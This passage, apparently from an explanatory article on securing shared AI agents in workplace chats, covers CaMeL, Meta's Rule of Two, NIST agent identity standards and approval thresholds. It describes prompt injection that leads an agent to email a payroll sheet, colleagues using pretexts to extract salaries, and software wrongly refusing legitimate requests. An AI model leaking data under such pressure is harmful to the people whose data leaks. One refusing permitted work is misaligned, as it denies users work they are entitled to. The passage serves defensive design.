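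The design would be awkward in an open channel. A Worker may not mention other users or reveal who has access, so it couldn't tell Tom to ask Priya, which would be the most helpful answer. Because it reads only Tom's conversation, it would also miss a warning from Lena. Fan and colleagues tested only what the agent wrote, and leave actions such as sending email or changing a database to future work. They also supplied the correct permissions, which a real company would have to write and keep up to date.

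### CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Two other approaches come from work on prompt injection. Yang and colleagues describe CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, as moving checks on capabilities and information flow outside the model. A capability check limits which actions a system may take. An information-flow check follows data from its source and stops it from reaching a forbidden destination. If text on a web page led the agent to try to email the salary sheet to a stranger, these checks could block the email.

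Such checks could also protect the sheet from Tom, but only if the policy distinguishes between the people in the channel. A policy that treats every chat message as a legitimate instruction, and only web pages and documents as untrusted, would let his request through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

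- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or under some other reliable check. The rule limits damage even if nobody spots the attack. An injected command can't send out private data if the agent has none or has no way to send it.

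Priya's agent reads colleagues' messages, can open the payroll folder and can send files, so it has all three properties if colleagues count as untrustworthy. Meta would let an email agent avoid the first property by reading messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. That gives little protection in an office, where Priya would put Tom on the trusted list. For the third property, the software should count any message to someone without permission as external, because a reply in the finance channel can show Tom the salaries without leaving the company.

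With these changes the rule suits a group chat fairly well. Priya could keep payroll out of the shared agent and use a private one for salaries, or she could require approval for every message that contains payroll data. Meta warns that users may confirm a request without reading it. It also says the rule supplements the older principle of *least privilege*, giving each program only the access it needs. The rule doesn't determine who may have access to what, so a shared agent also needs a permission table.

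### Standards for agent identity

Companies already have standards for logging people in and controlling what programs can access. In February 2026, NIST began to examine how these standards could apply to AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and invited comments until April.

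The candidates include OAuth, which issues tokens that let a program use a service with limited rights, and OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to confirm who somebody is. SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities, so that anyone reading a log can tell Priya's actions from her agent's. Next Generation Access Control describes permissions as a network of people, resources and attributes. It supports delegation, which Priya would need to let Lena approve requests while Priya is on holiday.

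Booth and colleagues asked some questions that apply directly to shared agents. One is how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and another is how to tie a human approval to the action it permits. They also asked what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a person may have the right to see each piece but not the combined result.

The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing. In August, NIST used the comments in a blog post about practices that cause trouble for agents, and noted that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades. Booth (2026) published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October.

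In mid-November, NCCoE's project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described a potential project and asked for comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The first phase covers agents inside companies and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. An owner who sets up an agent today can build on established standards, but NIST has not finished a guide to combining them.

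### Flexibility and the locked-out owner

The main objection to strict rules is that people share an agent because it can handle requests nobody planned for, and a permission table can't cover those. If Priya is ill and a real auditor arrives, the software will refuse a request that a sensible colleague would grant. If this happens often, people will find ways round the software. OpenAI concedes that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with fewer controls.

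OpenAI's reply is to apply the strictest controls only to consequential actions. Routine work continues, and a blocked user learns which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. The owner can start the agent with a narrow purpose and widen its access as evidence builds that the limits work.

A simple calculation shows where approval is worth the trouble. If a request is illegitimate with probability *p*, granting it would then cost *L*, and interrupting Priya costs *c*, the software should ask her when

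*pL* > *c*.

Suppose that asking someone to approve a request costs £2 in interrupted work and that one request in a hundred is illegitimate. If a wrongly booked room would cost £20, the expected loss is 20 pence, so asking isn't worthwhile. If a leaked salary sheet would cost £50,000, the expected loss is £500, so the agent should ask. The agent should not use the conversation to estimate how likely a request is to be illegitimate, because a good pretext makes that probability look small. Somebody should decide in advance which kinds of action need approval.

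Fixed rules can also be unfair. If they simply copy the company hierarchy, a director could take over a task that belongs to an intern. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent should judge authority by an explicit, auditable policy on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. An owner should record wrongful refusals as well as leaks.

Locking out the real owner is a more serious problem. If the software accepts approvals only from Priya's account and she loses access to it, she can no longer approve what her own agent does. Doug and Mira would have refused an owner in that position too. Making the agent more willing to believe people who say they are the locked-out owner would also help impostors, so the company has to set up a way to restore access in advance. It could name a second administrator, or tie Priya's rights to her job in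 the staff directory so that the IT department can move them to a new account after checking her identity in person.

Recovery may take hours, and a thief may be using the old account in the meantime. The software could let a few trusted colleagues pause the agent immediately without letting them read its files or change its owner. Someone might talk one of those colleagues into pausing it for no good reason, and the team would lose the use of the agent for an afternoon.
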